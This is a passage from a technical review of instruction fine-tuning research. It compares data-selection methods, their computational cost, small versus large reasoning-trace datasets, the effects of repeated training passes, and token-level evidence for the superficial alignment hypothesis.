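| Random, equal numbers from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
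| Random, from the pool as it stands | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Middling loss under the base model | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Highest loss under the base model | 34.2 | 30.4 |

RDS+ beat balanced random choice by more than nine points on the large pool. The comparison was unequal because RDS+ had queries from each test (8 for GSM8K, 50 for AlpacaEval, 500 for the reading test SQuAD), while random choice and IFD had none. The queries did not overlap with the questions used for scoring. The result shows that a selector can find suitable data for a test when it has sample queries from that test, but it is weaker evidence that a selector can find examples that are good in general.

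IFD's low average comes mostly from one test. On SQuAD, its model scored 46.6 and the model trained on randomly selected data scored 78.0, a difference that lowers IFD's average by about 4.5 points. On AlpacaEval, the IFD model scored higher, 44.6 to 29.0. IFD had selected mainly ShareGPT conversations, which teach a chatbot's style. SQuAD compares the words of an answer with a short reference, so chatty answers may have lost points there even when they were right.

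A developer usually wants one model for many purposes, so Ivison and colleagues also selected single training sets of 326,000 examples to cover all seven tests. Models trained on the RDS+ selection averaged 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection and 49.5 for the human-curated Tulu 2 mix. Training on 6% of the pool, selected by RDS+, worked about as well as training on all of it.

They then replaced the queries from the seven tests with questions from Arena-Hard, a collection of demanding requests to chatbots. RDS+ still averaged 50.4, which suggests that good general queries can replace queries from the tests. The finding did not hold for the Tulu 3 pool of 4.8 million examples. When the researchers chose 939,000 examples from it for Llama-3.1-8B, RDS+ averaged 76.1 with queries from the tests but only 67.3 with Arena-Hard questions, compared with 74.7 for balanced random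 selection. The Arena-Hard score was lower because RDS+ selected examples that matched the queries, which did not represent the tests. Reading comprehension in English and other languages suffered most.

Randomly chosen examples from that pool also beat the official Tulu 3 mix, which averaged 73.3. This does not make the official mix worse overall, because its developers had included safety data and other material whose effects the seven tests do not measure.

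### Why a larger pool can hurt

Most of the methods that used no queries did worse when selecting from the large pool than from the small one, even though a selector with more to choose from should do at least as well. A difference in average quality cannot be the reason, because the small pool was a sample of the large one and random selection did equally well on both.

The examples chosen from the larger pool had more extreme scores. Ten thousand examples are the top 5% of a pool of 200,000 but the top 0.17% of a pool of 5.8 million. At that extreme, a high score is more likely to come from an error in the scoring. Suppose that one example in a thousand has a fault that gives it a very high score. Such examples would fill 2% of the training set chosen from the small pool, which has 200 of them, and 58% of the set chosen from the large pool, which has 5,800.

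Real selectors have faults of this kind. Xia and colleagues found that the instructions selected by IFD from OpenHermes averaged only 42 tokens, which they attribute to how perplexity behaves on short texts. Selecting by highest loss favoured long responses to simple requests. A response can also have a high loss because it is garbled or wrong, which would help explain why this rule came last in the table.

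Examples with extreme scores also tend to resemble one another, so the training set loses variety. Xia and colleagues tested this by applying four of the selectors within clusters of similar examples, so that every part of the pool contributed. When examples were chosen by highest loss, clustering raised the result from 47.6 to 52.5 with Llama-3-8B and from 54.0 to 57.2 with Qwen2-7B. It helped the other selectors less and slightly lowered IFD's result with Qwen2-7B. Lost variety therefore seems to explain part of the problem, more for some scores than for others.

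A larger pool gives RDS+ a better chance of finding close matches to each query, and its GSM8K score rose from 20.9 to 33.9 as the pool grew. Selecting examples for each query and task in turn also protects variety. When Ivison and colleagues instead ranked examples by their average similarity to all seven tasks, the result fell from 50.9 to 47.9. Similarities to GSM8K were consistently higher than those to AlpacaEval, so maths examples would have displaced the others. Selecting by similarity does not guarantee better results, though, since the larger text-comparison model did slightly worse on the large pool.

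### The cost of selection

Saving computation is one of the main reasons to train on fewer examples, but scoring a pool of examples takes computation too. Diddee and Ippolito calculated the cost of scoring Alpaca's 52,000 examples, using the price of rented hardware or GPT-3.5 calls.

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Random choice, or taking the longest responses | Negligible |
| Scoring with AlpaGasus | $12.66 |
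| Scoring with DEITA | $33.80 |
| Scoring with IFD | $111.15 |
| Training on all 52,000 examples | $15.60 |

The apparent saving from using AlpaGasus instead of training on all the examples excludes the cost of training on the selected ones. If training costs rise in proportion to the number of examples, training on 10,000 adds about $3, which cancels the saving. Trying several selectors to find the best one multiplies the cost.

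The time IFD takes depends heavily on the model that does the scoring. Fu and colleagues scored a dataset of the same size in about 12 minutes on one graphics processor with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of IFD with a small scoring model took 8 minutes, while the original took 161. Some selectors designed to keep the training set varied are far slower. Xia and colleagues needed five to seven days on eight processors to choose a training set with one of them, and gave up on another selector that would have taken over 2,000 hours on 40 processors.

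For large pools, the computation needed for selection relative to training depends on the ratio of pool size to training set size. Processing a token takes about 2N operations for a model with N parameters, and training on it takes about 6N. Ivison and colleagues estimate that scoring P examples with RDS+ takes P/(3D) times as much computation as training on D of them for two epochs. Selecting 10,000 examples from 5.8 million takes nearly 200 times as much computation as training on them, while selecting 2.5 million takes less than training. When the researchers included the computation for selection, RDS+ outperformed random selection for the same total computation only at about 326,000 examples and above. They did not run LESS on all 5.8 million examples because it takes about four and a half times as much computation as RDS+ to score a pool.

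Selection is therefore least economical in the setting where researchers most often test it, a single training run on a few thousand examples. It becomes more economical if a developer reuses the scores for several models, which seems feasible with RDS+. The average score across eight trained models was 61.9 with a selector of 1.5 billion parameters, 63.0 with one of 7 billion, and 62.4 with one of 70 billion. The selector did not have to come from the same family as the model being trained.

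### Selectors from 2025 and 2026

Papers on newer selectors often report better results than both random selection and training on the full dataset. T-SHIRT refines IFD by counting only the response tokens that the request affects most, and favours examples whose score stays high and stable under small random changes. Jiang and colleagues place a similar example in the prompt and favour requests for which this makes the correct response harder to predict. Han and Huang favour examples that, placed in a prompt, make the responses to related requests easier to predict. *H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each conversation with a small number of learned features. It adds examples with features that are still rare in the training set, and gives more weight to examples that DEITA's quality model rates highly.

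| Study | Pool | Examples chosen | Random baseline | Model-judged tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 52,000 and 300,000 | 2,600 and 10,000 | On the smaller pool | AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, corrected for length or style |
| Jiang and colleagues | 52,002 and 63,655 | 1% to 15% | With one base model | Paired comparisons by GPT-4, and AlpacaEval |
| Han and Huang | Two of at most 70,000 | 10% | In a medical test only | Paired comparisons by GPT-4.1-mini, and others |
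| Cui and colleagues | 939,343 | 50,000 | Yes | Three tests judged by CompassJudger-1-32B |

Much of T-SHIRT's advantage over random choice comes from one test, GSM8K. Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 57.6 over eight tests when trained on the 5% that T-SHIRT selected from a version of Alpaca with GPT-4 responses, compared with 49.7 for a random 5% and 52.5 for the full dataset. But the model trained on the random 5% scored only 33% on GSM8K, while the model trained on the full dataset scored 77% and those trained on data chosen by any other method scored at least 82%. Without GSM8K, T-SHIRT's lead over random choice shrinks from 7.9 points to 1.4. Fu and colleagues don't explain the low score, and repeating the random draw would have shown whether it was a fluke. Choosing the longest responses, which takes almost no computation, gave an average of 56.9.

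Jiang and colleagues report the smallest training set, 520 of Alpaca's 52,002 examples. When GPT-4 compared answers, Llama-2-7B trained on this subset beat the same model trained on the full dataset, with wins exceeding losses by about 13% of the prompts. Its average score on standard tests was 56.2, compared with 55.3 for the full dataset. The researchers showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders to cancel out any preference for position, but they describe no correction for length in these comparisons, so longer answers may explain the win.

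They also found that random subsets of Alpaca always did worse than the full dataset. Diddee and Ippolito, who used the same base model, found that random subsets of their pools often did better than the full pools. They had not tuned the training settings for the full datasets and warn that this may explain some of the difference. Few of the newer studies address this problem. Fu and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues took their training settings from earlier work and, for each pool, used the same settings for small subsets and the full dataset. Moon and colleagues showed that such settings can reverse a comparison between two datasets, so outperforming a model trained on the full dataset with untuned settings is weak evidence that the discarded examples were harmful.

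In their main experiments, Han and Huang compared their selector with the full dataset and with other selectors, but not with random selection. The full dataset did worse on most tests but better on GSM8K with the WizardLM pool, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.4% with all the data and 52.8% with the selected examples. The medical experiment did include random selection. On a set of medical exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.0% when fine-tuned on the selected 30% of the data, 29.5% on a random 30%, and 44.2% on all the data. On two other medical tests, the selected examples beat the random ones by a wide margin but did worse than the full dataset.

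Their work also shows how little the examples chosen by different selection methods overlap. On the version of Alpaca with GPT-4 responses, the top tenth by IFD and the top tenth by in-prompt benefit had 10% of their examples in common, as expected by chance. Yet models trained on either tenth beat the model trained on the full dataset. Since the two subsets were so different, this is probably because the full dataset is easy to beat, not because each method found the few examples that matter.

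Cui and colleagues provide the hardest test of the four. They selected from the Tulu 3 mix, which its developers had already curated, and reran the older selectors under the same conditions. The table gives their overall average, half of which comes from six benchmarks with checkable answers and half from three scored by a model judge.

| Base model | Random | IFD | DEITA | H-MSAE | All 939,000 examples |
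|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.3 | 44.3 | 44.1 | 46.3 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.5 | 56.6 | 55.2 | 58.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3 | 60.2 | 57.7 | 61.6 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 51.8 | 53.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.1 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 51.3 | 49.9 |

H-MSAE beat random choice with every base model, but it did not always beat the full dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B, the full dataset won, leading 70.4 to 63.0 on the tests with checkable answers. Random choice scored 64.6 on those tests, more than any selector. This full-data model is also the most credible one in the study, because its GSM8K score of 76.7% is close to the 76.2% that the Tulu 3 developers reported for theirs. With Mistral-7B, H-MSAE beat the full dataset only because the full-data model scored an oddly low 35% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which the model trained on randomly chosen examples scored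 76%.

The Qwen3 results are more favourable to selection. Qwen3 is a newer family than the other two, and its base models may already do much of what the Tulu 3 examples teach, so most of the pool would add little. Even so, H-MSAE and the full dataset were within a point of each other on the checkable tests at all three sizes, and nearly all of H-MSAE's advantage was in the model judge's scores. The method reserves more places for long conversations, which may have raised those scores.

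With Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, IFD beat random selection on the judged tests but lost to it on the checkable ones. Ivison and colleagues had earlier found a similar split, with IFD ahead of random selection on AlpacaEval and behind it on SQuAD. Whether IFD does better on average therefore depends partly on how much weight the judged tests get.

Cui and colleagues also ran a comparison that removes much of the doubt about length. They selected conversations at random, using the same quotas for short and long ones as H-MSAE, and trained Qwen3-4B three times on each set. H-MSAE averaged 58.9 and random selection 56.6, and H-MSAE did better on both the checkable and the judged tests. Selecting by DEITA's older quality ratings alone, under the same quotas, reached 58.1, about two thirds of H-MSAE's improvement over random selection.

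## Is a small dataset enough to teach reasoning?

Small, carefully chosen datasets have produced their most striking results when the responses contain a long chain of thought. A chain of thought is a written reasoning trace, often thousands of tokens long, in which a model tries an approach, checks it and sometimes starts again before answering. OpenAI's o1 made such traces the usual way to solve hard problems, and OpenAI attributed the model's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning. In early 2025, two groups matched an early version of o1 in competition mathematics by fine-tuning an existing model on a thousand traces or fewer. Other groups have since achieved more with a million or more traces. A 2026 experiment suggests that the number of passes over the data can matter as much as the size of the dataset.

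### How two groups chose their traces

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. Removing failed requests and badly formatted questions left 51,581. They took 384 of these directly from sources they trusted. From the rest, they removed every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could answer, which left 24,496. They then repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, favouring questions with long traces, until they had 1,000 questions covering 50 subjects.

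For *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of maths problems. They used a small model to remove the easy ones, then kept only those that much stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, rarely solved. After balancing the topics, they had 817 problems. They gathered solutions from people and several models, discarded those with wrong answers, and read the rest together to decide what makes a good solution. The best solutions explained difficult steps at length, covered easy ones briefly and often checked intermediate results. The researchers then used rules and a language model to pick a solution of this kind for each problem.

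Both groups fine-tuned the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from Alibaba. Training on the s1 data took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME, on MATH500 (500 competition problems of varying difficulty) and on GPQA.

| Model | Tested by | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Muennighoff and colleagues | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
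| After 1,000 s1 examples | Muennighoff and colleagues | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| Before fine-tuning | Ye and colleagues | 16.5% | 79.4% | 48.0% |
| After 817 LIMO examples | Ye and colleagues | 57.1% | 94.8% | 66.7% |

The improvements are large, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Before this fine-tuning, the same model scored 26.7% in one study and 16.5% in the other. The exam has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Muennighoff and colleagues generated one answer per problem, while Ye and colleagues averaged over 16.

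Part of the best s1 result came from a change at test time. When the model was about to end its reasoning, the researchers suppressed the marker that closes the trace and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work. They call this budget forcing, and it can also cut reasoning short by inserting the closing marker to make the model answer. Longer reasoning raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems.

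The model trained on 1,000 traces did not match the best score achieved at the time by fine-tuning alone. DeepSeek had trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 examples generated with R1, and it scored 72.6% on the same exam. Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether 1,000 examples could ever reach that level.

### What the selection contributed

To test their selection method, Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same model on other subsets of their pool. With a thousand random questions, it scored 36.7% on AIME and 90.6% on MATH500, compared with 50.0% and 93.0% with the selected thousand. Selection therefore seems to have helped most on the hardest problems. On MATH500, the random set produced nearly three quarters of the improvement that the selected set did. With questions chosen only for variety of subject, the model scored 26.7% on AIME, no better than before fine-tuning.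 Choosing only the questions with the longest traces led to the best GPQA score of the thousand-example sets, 59.6%, but worse results overall than the full method.

Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME, one more problem solved than with the selected thousand. The researchers conclude that the extra data brought no substantial gain, but their 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the comparison could have missed a large benefit. Too little training probably doesn't explain the small difference, because the full set took 56 times as much computing time, roughly in proportion to its size.

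Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on LIMO and on two larger datasets, then compared the results on ten tests. The model trained on LIMO averaged 72.8%. The model trained on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath averaged 32.3%, below the starting model's 49.9%. This is weak evidence against volume, because NuminaMath's solutions also differ in kind from LIMO's, and the researchers attribute the drop to those solutions.

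Their other comparison model, trained on OpenThoughts-114K, a set of 114,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, averaged 58.3%. This baseline looks too weak. It scored 42.9% on GPQA, lower than before training. *Open Thoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports 44.1% on GPQA's Diamond subset for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same dataset. A model more than four times as large should not do worse, so the training or test settings may have lowered its score.

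The LIMO experiments that changed one property at a time are more informative. In one, DeepSeek-R1 wrote solutions to three sets of 500 problems, with easy competition problems in the first, harder ones in the second, and past AIME problems in the third. The model trained on the AIME set scored 51.5% on the 2024 exam, about 16 points more than with easier problems, though even those roughly doubled the model's score from before fine-tuning. The AIME set came within six points of the full LIMO set without its elaborate selection. Practice with the same style of exam may explain part of that result.

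Another experiment used the same 500 problems throughout but varied the quality of the training solutions across five grades. Models trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME and 12 points higher on MATH500 than models trained on the worst. The worst solutions mostly listed steps, while the best also included explanations and checks. Models trained on better solutions also wrote longer answers, so the experiment does not separate the effect of quality from the effect of length.

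The length of reasoning traces may matter in its own right. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the common view is that longer traces teach better, and one study found that length mattered more than difficulty. Another found that accuracy rises with length and then falls, and that the best length is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models.

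Whether a trace ends in a correct answer seems to matter less than one might expect. Only 53.6% of the s1 traces did. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering out bad answers, and none clearly beat keeping them all. Kopiczko and colleagues trained one model on traces with wrong final answers and another on traces with correct ones. After 16 passes through the data, the model trained on wrong answers scored 40.0% on the 2024 AIME and 33.3% on the 2025 exam, compared with 37.3% and 34.2% for the model trained on correct answers. A trace can contain many sound steps and still end in a wrong answer, so these results don't show that a trace full of bad reasoning would teach as well.

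### How much the model already knew

These results do not show that a thousand examples can teach a model to reason from scratch. Alibaba had already pretrained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on a great deal of mathematics and code and fine-tuned it to follow instructions, and it could already solve about four fifths of MATH500. The same number of examples might achieve little with a model that had seen less mathematics.

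Both groups accept most of this. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model can already reason after pretraining and that their fine-tuning "just activates it", much as Zhou and colleagues had argued for LIMA. Ye and colleagues propose that a few examples suffice if the model already has the relevant knowledge and has room to write out its reasoning. They point out that Llama 3's developers used 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical data, about twice the total used for Llama 2 (1.8 trillion).

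Ye and colleagues tested the first condition by training an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the LIMO examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer Qwen2.5 model trained on the same examples. The examples were not enough for the older model, most likely because Qwen2.5 had better mathematical training, though the two models' post-training also differed.

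Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3, which had no training as assistants, and still got large improvements from a few thousand reasoning traces or fewer, so earlier instruction training is not necessary. The models may still have learned the mathematics before fine-tuning, because developers now often follow general pretraining with a stage of carefully chosen text meant to extend a model's abilities.

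### What a million traces add

Guha and colleagues found that adding reasoning traces kept improving accuracy, whereas the gains should soon stop if fine-tuning only activated an existing ability. In more than 1,000 experiments, they varied one step of data preparation at a time, generated 31,600 examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. They then combined the best choices and measured accuracy with between 316 and 31,600 examples. Average accuracy rose with the number of examples, more clearly in mathematics and code than in science.

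The final dataset has 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. The model trained on all of it averaged 84.2% on three mathematics tests, compared with 71.6% after training on 31,600 maths examples from the same teacher. The average was therefore about 13 points higher with 27 times as many maths examples, or 2 to 3 points for each doubling. This slow but persistent growth resembles the power laws found for school mathematics.

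A better recipe could help as much as a larger dataset. The table lists the project's 7-billion-parameter models, starting with the one trained on the dataset that preceded the project.

| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% | 31.8% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% | 44.1% |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% | 47.0% |
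| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% | 53.7% |

Between the last two rows, the dataset grew by a fifth, yet accuracy on the 2025 exam rose by nearly 15 points. The researchers had changed the questions, the number of answers to each and the teacher model. Questions from one or two good sources worked better than a mixture of 16, and choosing difficult questions, or those that drew long answers, worked better than choosing at random. Using QwQ-32B as the teacher instead of DeepSeek-R1 raised the average on mathematics tests from 64.8% to 71.6%, although R1 scored higher on several benchmarks.

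The number of different questions mattered little. Guha and colleagues compared datasets of 31,600 examples with 1, 4 or 16 answers per question. Results were similar in science and code, while 4 answers per question worked best in mathematics. About 2,000 questions with 16 answers each could therefore train a model roughly as well as 31,600 questions with one answer each. The final dataset of 1.2 million examples also has 16 answers per question, so it contains only about 75,000 distinct questions.

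Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the same trade-off on a larger scale in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, on seven datasets of 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, with responses from DeepSeek-R1. They trained on each dataset until accuracy stopped rising, so the smaller sets did not suffer from too few passes. Accuracy on mathematics and code rose as the data grew. In the last step, they kept about the same questions but nearly doubled the responses to each, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 41.3% to 49.3%.

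To compare the value of new questions and new responses, they fitted this equation to the seven results:

`z = a × log2(x) + b × log2(y) + c`

Here z is average accuracy over four tests, x is the number of distinct questions and y is the number of responses to each. Before fitting, they rescaled both logarithms to have the same spread. The fitted values were 4.8 for a and 2.6 for b, so accuracy varied more with the number of questions than with the number of responses. The equation fits very well (R² of 0.989), but it has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only seven data points, and the largest datasets had both more questions and more responses. Because of the rescaling, the constants also do not compare the value of one extra question with that of one extra response. These constants do not contradict the finding of Guha and colleagues, who held the total number of examples fixed.

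The two larger projects seem to conflict with the s1 result, in which 59,000 examples did hardly better than 1,000. The difference in measurement explains at least some of the conflict. Liu and colleagues generated 64 answers to each AIME problem, which reduced the standard deviation of a 2024 exam score to 0.7 points. With one answer per problem, random variation could easily hide a real improvement of several points. The larger projects also trained models with 7 billion parameters instead of 32 billion, and a smaller model may have more left to learn from additional traces.

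Reinforcement learning reduces the advantage of a larger fine-tuning set. Liu and colleagues continued training two of their models, which had learned from different amounts of data, with rewards for correct answers. The gap between them on the 2024 AIME shrank from 6.6 points to 1.6, with the model trained on more data still ahead. The other model could apparently learn by trial and error part of what the additional traces taught.

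Adding poorer data can undo the benefit. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter and colleagues, 2025) found that doubling the amount of mixed-quality fine-tuning data lowered accuracy in mathematics. *From Weeks to Hours* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as a reason to choose examples before having a teacher model write full traces. Its method, SFTProbe, has the teacher write only the first 100 tokens of a response and estimates the problem's difficulty from the loss on those tokens. After dropping easy problems, it uses the first 1,000 tokens to group traces that would teach the student model similar things, then samples evenly across the groups.

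With 5,000 examples chosen in this way, their model matched one trained on the 89,000 maths examples in OpenThoughts-114K. With 7,500, it scored 2.5 points higher. Selection may not fully explain these results, because QwQ-32B wrote the traces for SFTProbe, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote those in OpenThoughts-114K. Guha and colleagues had found that this change of teacher alone improved maths results considerably. In medicine, a model trained on 1,000 examples generated with SFTProbe scored within 0.6 points of one trained on a curated set of 23,000. By the researchers' figures, training on a random 1,000 would have given a score only about 2.5 points below that of the full set. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first thousand examples, however they were chosen.

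### Repeating a few traces

All these comparisons change the dataset, and many also change how long the model trains. Kopiczko and colleagues fixed training at 51,200 gradient updates for every row of the table, with one example per update. They drew nested sets of 200 to 51,200 examples from the Olmo 3 fine-tuning data, using traces of up to 10,000 tokens. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA.

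| Passes | Examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo 3 scored 39% after 32 passes over 1,600 examples and 17% after one pass over 51,200. But Qwen3-8B did best with 3,200 examples and Qwen3-4B with 6,400, so the smallest dataset was not always the best. With 400 examples, Qwen3-4B lost most of its gain. Models stopped improving at about the point where they could predict nearly every token of their training traces. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore suggest using accuracy on the training tokens to decide when to stop training.

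Extra traces can still help. In another experiment, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on maths solutions written by Qwen3-8B. Raising the number of examples from 400 to 1,600 while keeping the number of passes at 16 increased average accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5%. With solutions from a much weaker teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, the same increase in data raised accuracy only from 20.6% to 20.8%. More data thus helped when the teacher was good and the model saw each example often enough. In the main experiment, the number of updates was fixed, so adding examples meant repeating each one less often.

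The choice of learning rate does not explain the advantage of repetition. For each model, the researchers tried several rates with one pass over 51,200 examples and used the one with the best benchmark accuracy for every other run. Any bias from this choice would favour the single pass. The rate might be far from ideal for many passes, in which case the true advantage of repetition would be larger.

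A more serious concern is that repetition may have taught the model only to finish its responses, not to reason better. Unfinished responses count as wrong, and Olmo 3 completed only 24% of its responses within the 30,000-token limit after one pass through its training data, compared with 89% after 32 passes. Both versions had trained on the same number of responses, counting repeats, so the improvement came from seeing the same responses again rather than from seeing more endings.

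Kopiczko and colleagues give a breakdown for GPQA, based on four responses to each of 198 questions.

| Passes | Examples | Finished responses | Correct responses | Correct among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 244 of 792 | 105 | 43.0% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 488 of 792 | 223 | 45.7% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 781 of 792 | 317 | 40.6% |

Among finished responses, accuracy did not improve with repetition (43.0% for the single-pass model and 40.6% for the model trained with repetition). The whole gain on GPQA may therefore have come from finishing more responses. However, this comparison may favor the single-pass model, which probably finished the easier questions more often.

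If the single-pass model had guessed among the four options on each of its 548 unfinished questions, it would have got about 137 more right, raising its total from 105 to 242. The full gain on GPQA was from 105 to 317, so finishing the questions accounts for at least roughly 65% of it, unless the model's forced answers would have been less accurate than guesses.

This calculation does not apply to AIME, where guessing is almost useless. Researchers could use budget forcing as a direct test, inserting the closing marker when the single-pass model runs out of tokens, asking for its best answer and measuring how much of the gap remains. Until someone does this, the difference between 17% and 39% is good evidence that repetition makes a model more useful, but weaker evidence that it improves the model's reasoning.

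Liu and colleagues found that repetition also helped with much larger datasets. Even with 2.2 million examples, accuracy rose until about the fifth pass. They suspect that some overfitting helps because a model writing a long answer must build on its own earlier tokens, whereas in training it always continues correct text. A small mistake early in a trace can lead the model into text unlike anything it trained on. Memorising the training traces may make such mistakes rarer, though they did not test this explanation. The s1 and LIMO models also trained for several passes, 5 and 15 respectively, so repetition as well as selection contributed to their success.

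### Why repetition hurts in other settings

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 study by Baseten, which sells AI model hosting and training, gives nearly the opposite advice. It recommends adding new examples and stopping after about two passes. The data came from four customers' tasks in security, leasing, customer support and documents. A model drafted each training response, and an evaluator sent it back for revision until it passed a test the customer had helped design. The researchers then fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and for some runs a smaller Qwen3 model.

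New examples lowered the loss on unseen data in every comparison. Training on 10,000 different examples gave a loss 16% lower on average than the same amount of training on 5,000 repeated ones. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered it by a further 6%. With 5,000 examples, the loss started rising after about the second pass, and by the eighth pass it had risen by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks.

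More passes also damaged abilities outside the task. When the researchers trained all the parameters of Qwen3-8B on the customer support data, its IFEval score fell from 78% before training to 73% after two passes and 34% after eight. IFEval scores fell with repetition in about half of the combinations of model, method and task, most steeply on the tasks that depended heavily on instructions. A company that might later change its instructions to the model would have good reason to stop training early.

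The two studies agree more than their recommendations suggest. Kopiczko and colleagues also saw the loss on unseen traces rise with repetition while accuracy improved. In the Baseten experiments, the judged quality of the model's work on its own task held steady or improved through eight passes while the loss worsened. The main evidence for new examples is therefore a loss that did not track task quality as the number of passes grew. Baseten's tests of task quality with 10,000 and 15,000 examples used only 50 cases each and were too noisy to settle the matter.

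The main difference is probably the starting model. Baseten started with models that already followed instructions well and could lose that ability. Kopiczko and colleagues started with base models that had not been through assistant training and so had less of that ability to lose. They checked for lost knowledge and found that, on MMLU, repeated training on 200 examples did less damage than one pass over a larger set. But that test compares the probabilities of fixed answer options, so it would not detect whether a model had stopped obeying a word limit.

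Response length probably matters too. A model learning to write reasoning traces of thousands of tokens gains a lot from learning when to stop, and repeating the examples seems to teach this. A model that already writes complete answers to customers doesn't need to learn this, so repetition mostly strengthens habits specific to the task at the expense of others.

Baseten's learning rate may also have made repetition look more harmful than it is. The researchers chose their rates for single passes over 5,000 examples and kept them for longer training. When they trained one model for eight passes without lowering the rate, its IFEval score fell to 15%, compared with 39% when the rate declined as usual. The size of the updates therefore contributed to the damage, and a lower rate might have allowed more passes with less damage.

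Fine-tuning the same base model and its instruction-tuned version on both kinds of data would separate these explanations. The experiment would need to record accuracy, the share of finished responses and the IFEval score after each pass. It would also need to test how well the learned behaviour persists after further training, since heavy repetition might make it more fragile.

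## What does instruction fine-tuning change in a model?

A higher test score after fine-tuning doesn't show whether a model learned something new or only began to use what it had already learned. The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts that it mostly does the second. Researchers have tested this by comparing fine-tuned models with their base models token by token, by looking for ways to get the same behaviour with less training, and by training only some of the parameters. Most of the results indicate that a model needs very little training to learn the form of an assistant's answers. Accuracy in mathematics depends partly on deeper changes to the model. Models learn new facts slowly, and learning them can damage their existing knowledge.

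### Comparing models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, gave 1,000 requests to a fine-tuned model and recorded its answers, which it generated by always taking the most probable token. For each position in an answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer up to that point, and checked how it ranked the token the fine-tuned model had chosen. They called a position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if it ranked it second or third, and shifted if it ranked it lower.

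Lin and colleagues give the shares for three pairs of models in the 2024 conference version of their paper. Llama-2-7B-Chat had both supervised training and reinforcement learning, while the other two fine-tuned models had only the supervised training.

| Base model | Fine-tuned model | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
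| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

The shifted tokens were mostly words that set the tone or organise the answer, such as "Thank", "Here" and "However". They also included the marker that ends a response and words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carry the content were mostly unshifted. For example, when a user asked for the smallest breed of dog, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first at that point in the answer. It could also complete the answer fluently from the opening "Thank you for asking! The". The differences were largest at the start of an answer. After about five tokens, the fine-tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

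These shares probably make the two models look more alike than they are. At every position, the base model continued text that the fine-tuned model had written, and much of any text is easy to predict from what precedes it. Two unrelated language models would also agree on many tokens, but Lin and colleagues don't report how many. However, they formatted the request differently for the two models, which may have caused some of the shifts.

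The token counts show that fine-tuning changes few of a model's choices, but they don't show that those changes are simple. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) make this point with a chess example in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, yet working out which of its other moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

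### A prompt in place of training

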